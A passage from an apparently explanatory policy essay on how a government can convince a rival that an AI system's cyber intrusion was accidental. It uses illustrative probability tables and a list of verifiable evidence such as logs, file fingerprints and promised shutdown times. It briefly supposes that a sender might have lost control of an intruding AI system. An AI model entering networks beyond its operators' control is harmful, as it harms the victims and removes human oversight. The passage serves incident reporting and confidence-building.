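These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table adds two other possibilities and a more suspicious receiver, who initially assigns only a 0.2 probability to an accident.

| What arrives | Probability if accident | Probability if deliberate | Belief, starting from 0.5 | Belief, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
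| A claim with evidence that is hard to fake | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| A claim with evidence that is easier to fake | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A claim without evidence is still better than silence. If the receiver expects an innocent government to speak up, silence lowers the receiver's belief in the sender's innocence from 0.5 to 0.2. Good evidence helps much more than a claim alone, especially when the receiver is suspicious, and its value depends almost entirely on how hard it is for a deceiver to produce.

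A government that ordered an intrusion would have accurate records of it, so a list of correct times and addresses proves that the sender knows about the operation, but not that it was an accident. The most convincing evidence is something a real attacker would be reluctant to give up, such as a complete list of the machines the AI system had entered, including those the victim hadn't found. An attacker who sent that list would lose the access the attack was meant to gain.

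Several kinds of evidence would pass at least part of this test without revealing how a model works or how an intelligence service collects information:

| Evidence to send | How the receiver could check it | What the sender can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Times and network addresses | Compare them with its own logs | How the company's monitors work |
| Fingerprints of files the system left behind | Search its own machines for matches | The model's weights and instructions |
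| Names of captured accounts and machines | Look for intruders there, then lock them out | The method of entry, if locking them out is enough |
| A time at which the sender will stop the system | Watch whether the activity ends | The controls used to stop it |
| Names of other victims, with their consent | Ask them | Their private data |
| A test plan whose fingerprint the sender shared before the test | Check that the plan matches the fingerprint | Plans for all other tests |

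Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. A shutdown at the promised time shows that the sender can stop the system, so the receiver may ask why it didn't do so earlier. If the sender really has lost control, it can't offer this proof. A test plan whose fingerprint was recorded before the incident can't have been written afterward, but a careful deceiver could have prepared a false plan in advance. Other victims, especially in the sender's own country, make a deliberate attack on one rival less likely but don't rule it out. Several of these together would be much harder to fake than any one alone.

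The sender also has to leave out convenient falsehoods, such as China's claim in 2023 that its balloon had a civilian purpose. If the receiver knows that one detail is false, it will think it more likely that the sender is lying about the rest.

An agreed form would help officials remember the useful details when they are in a hurry. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in their proposal for a notification channel, suggest basing such a form on existing work, including the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. Those sources are a good start for describing what happened and who was harmed. A form for rival governments would also need fields for the evidence above, since the reader may suspect that the sender caused the harm on purpose. The American warning to Russia in October 2016 lacked such details at first.

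In the example, the chance that a guilty government claims an accident is 0.6. The joint reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose could also lower that chance over time if they made lying riskier. If the prospect of a review cut it to 0.3, a claim without supporting evidence would raise the probability of an accident from 0.5 to 0.75, instead of to 0.6. But neither government would have much reason to assume the lower figure until the reviews had covered a few embarrassing incidents and the explanations had held up.
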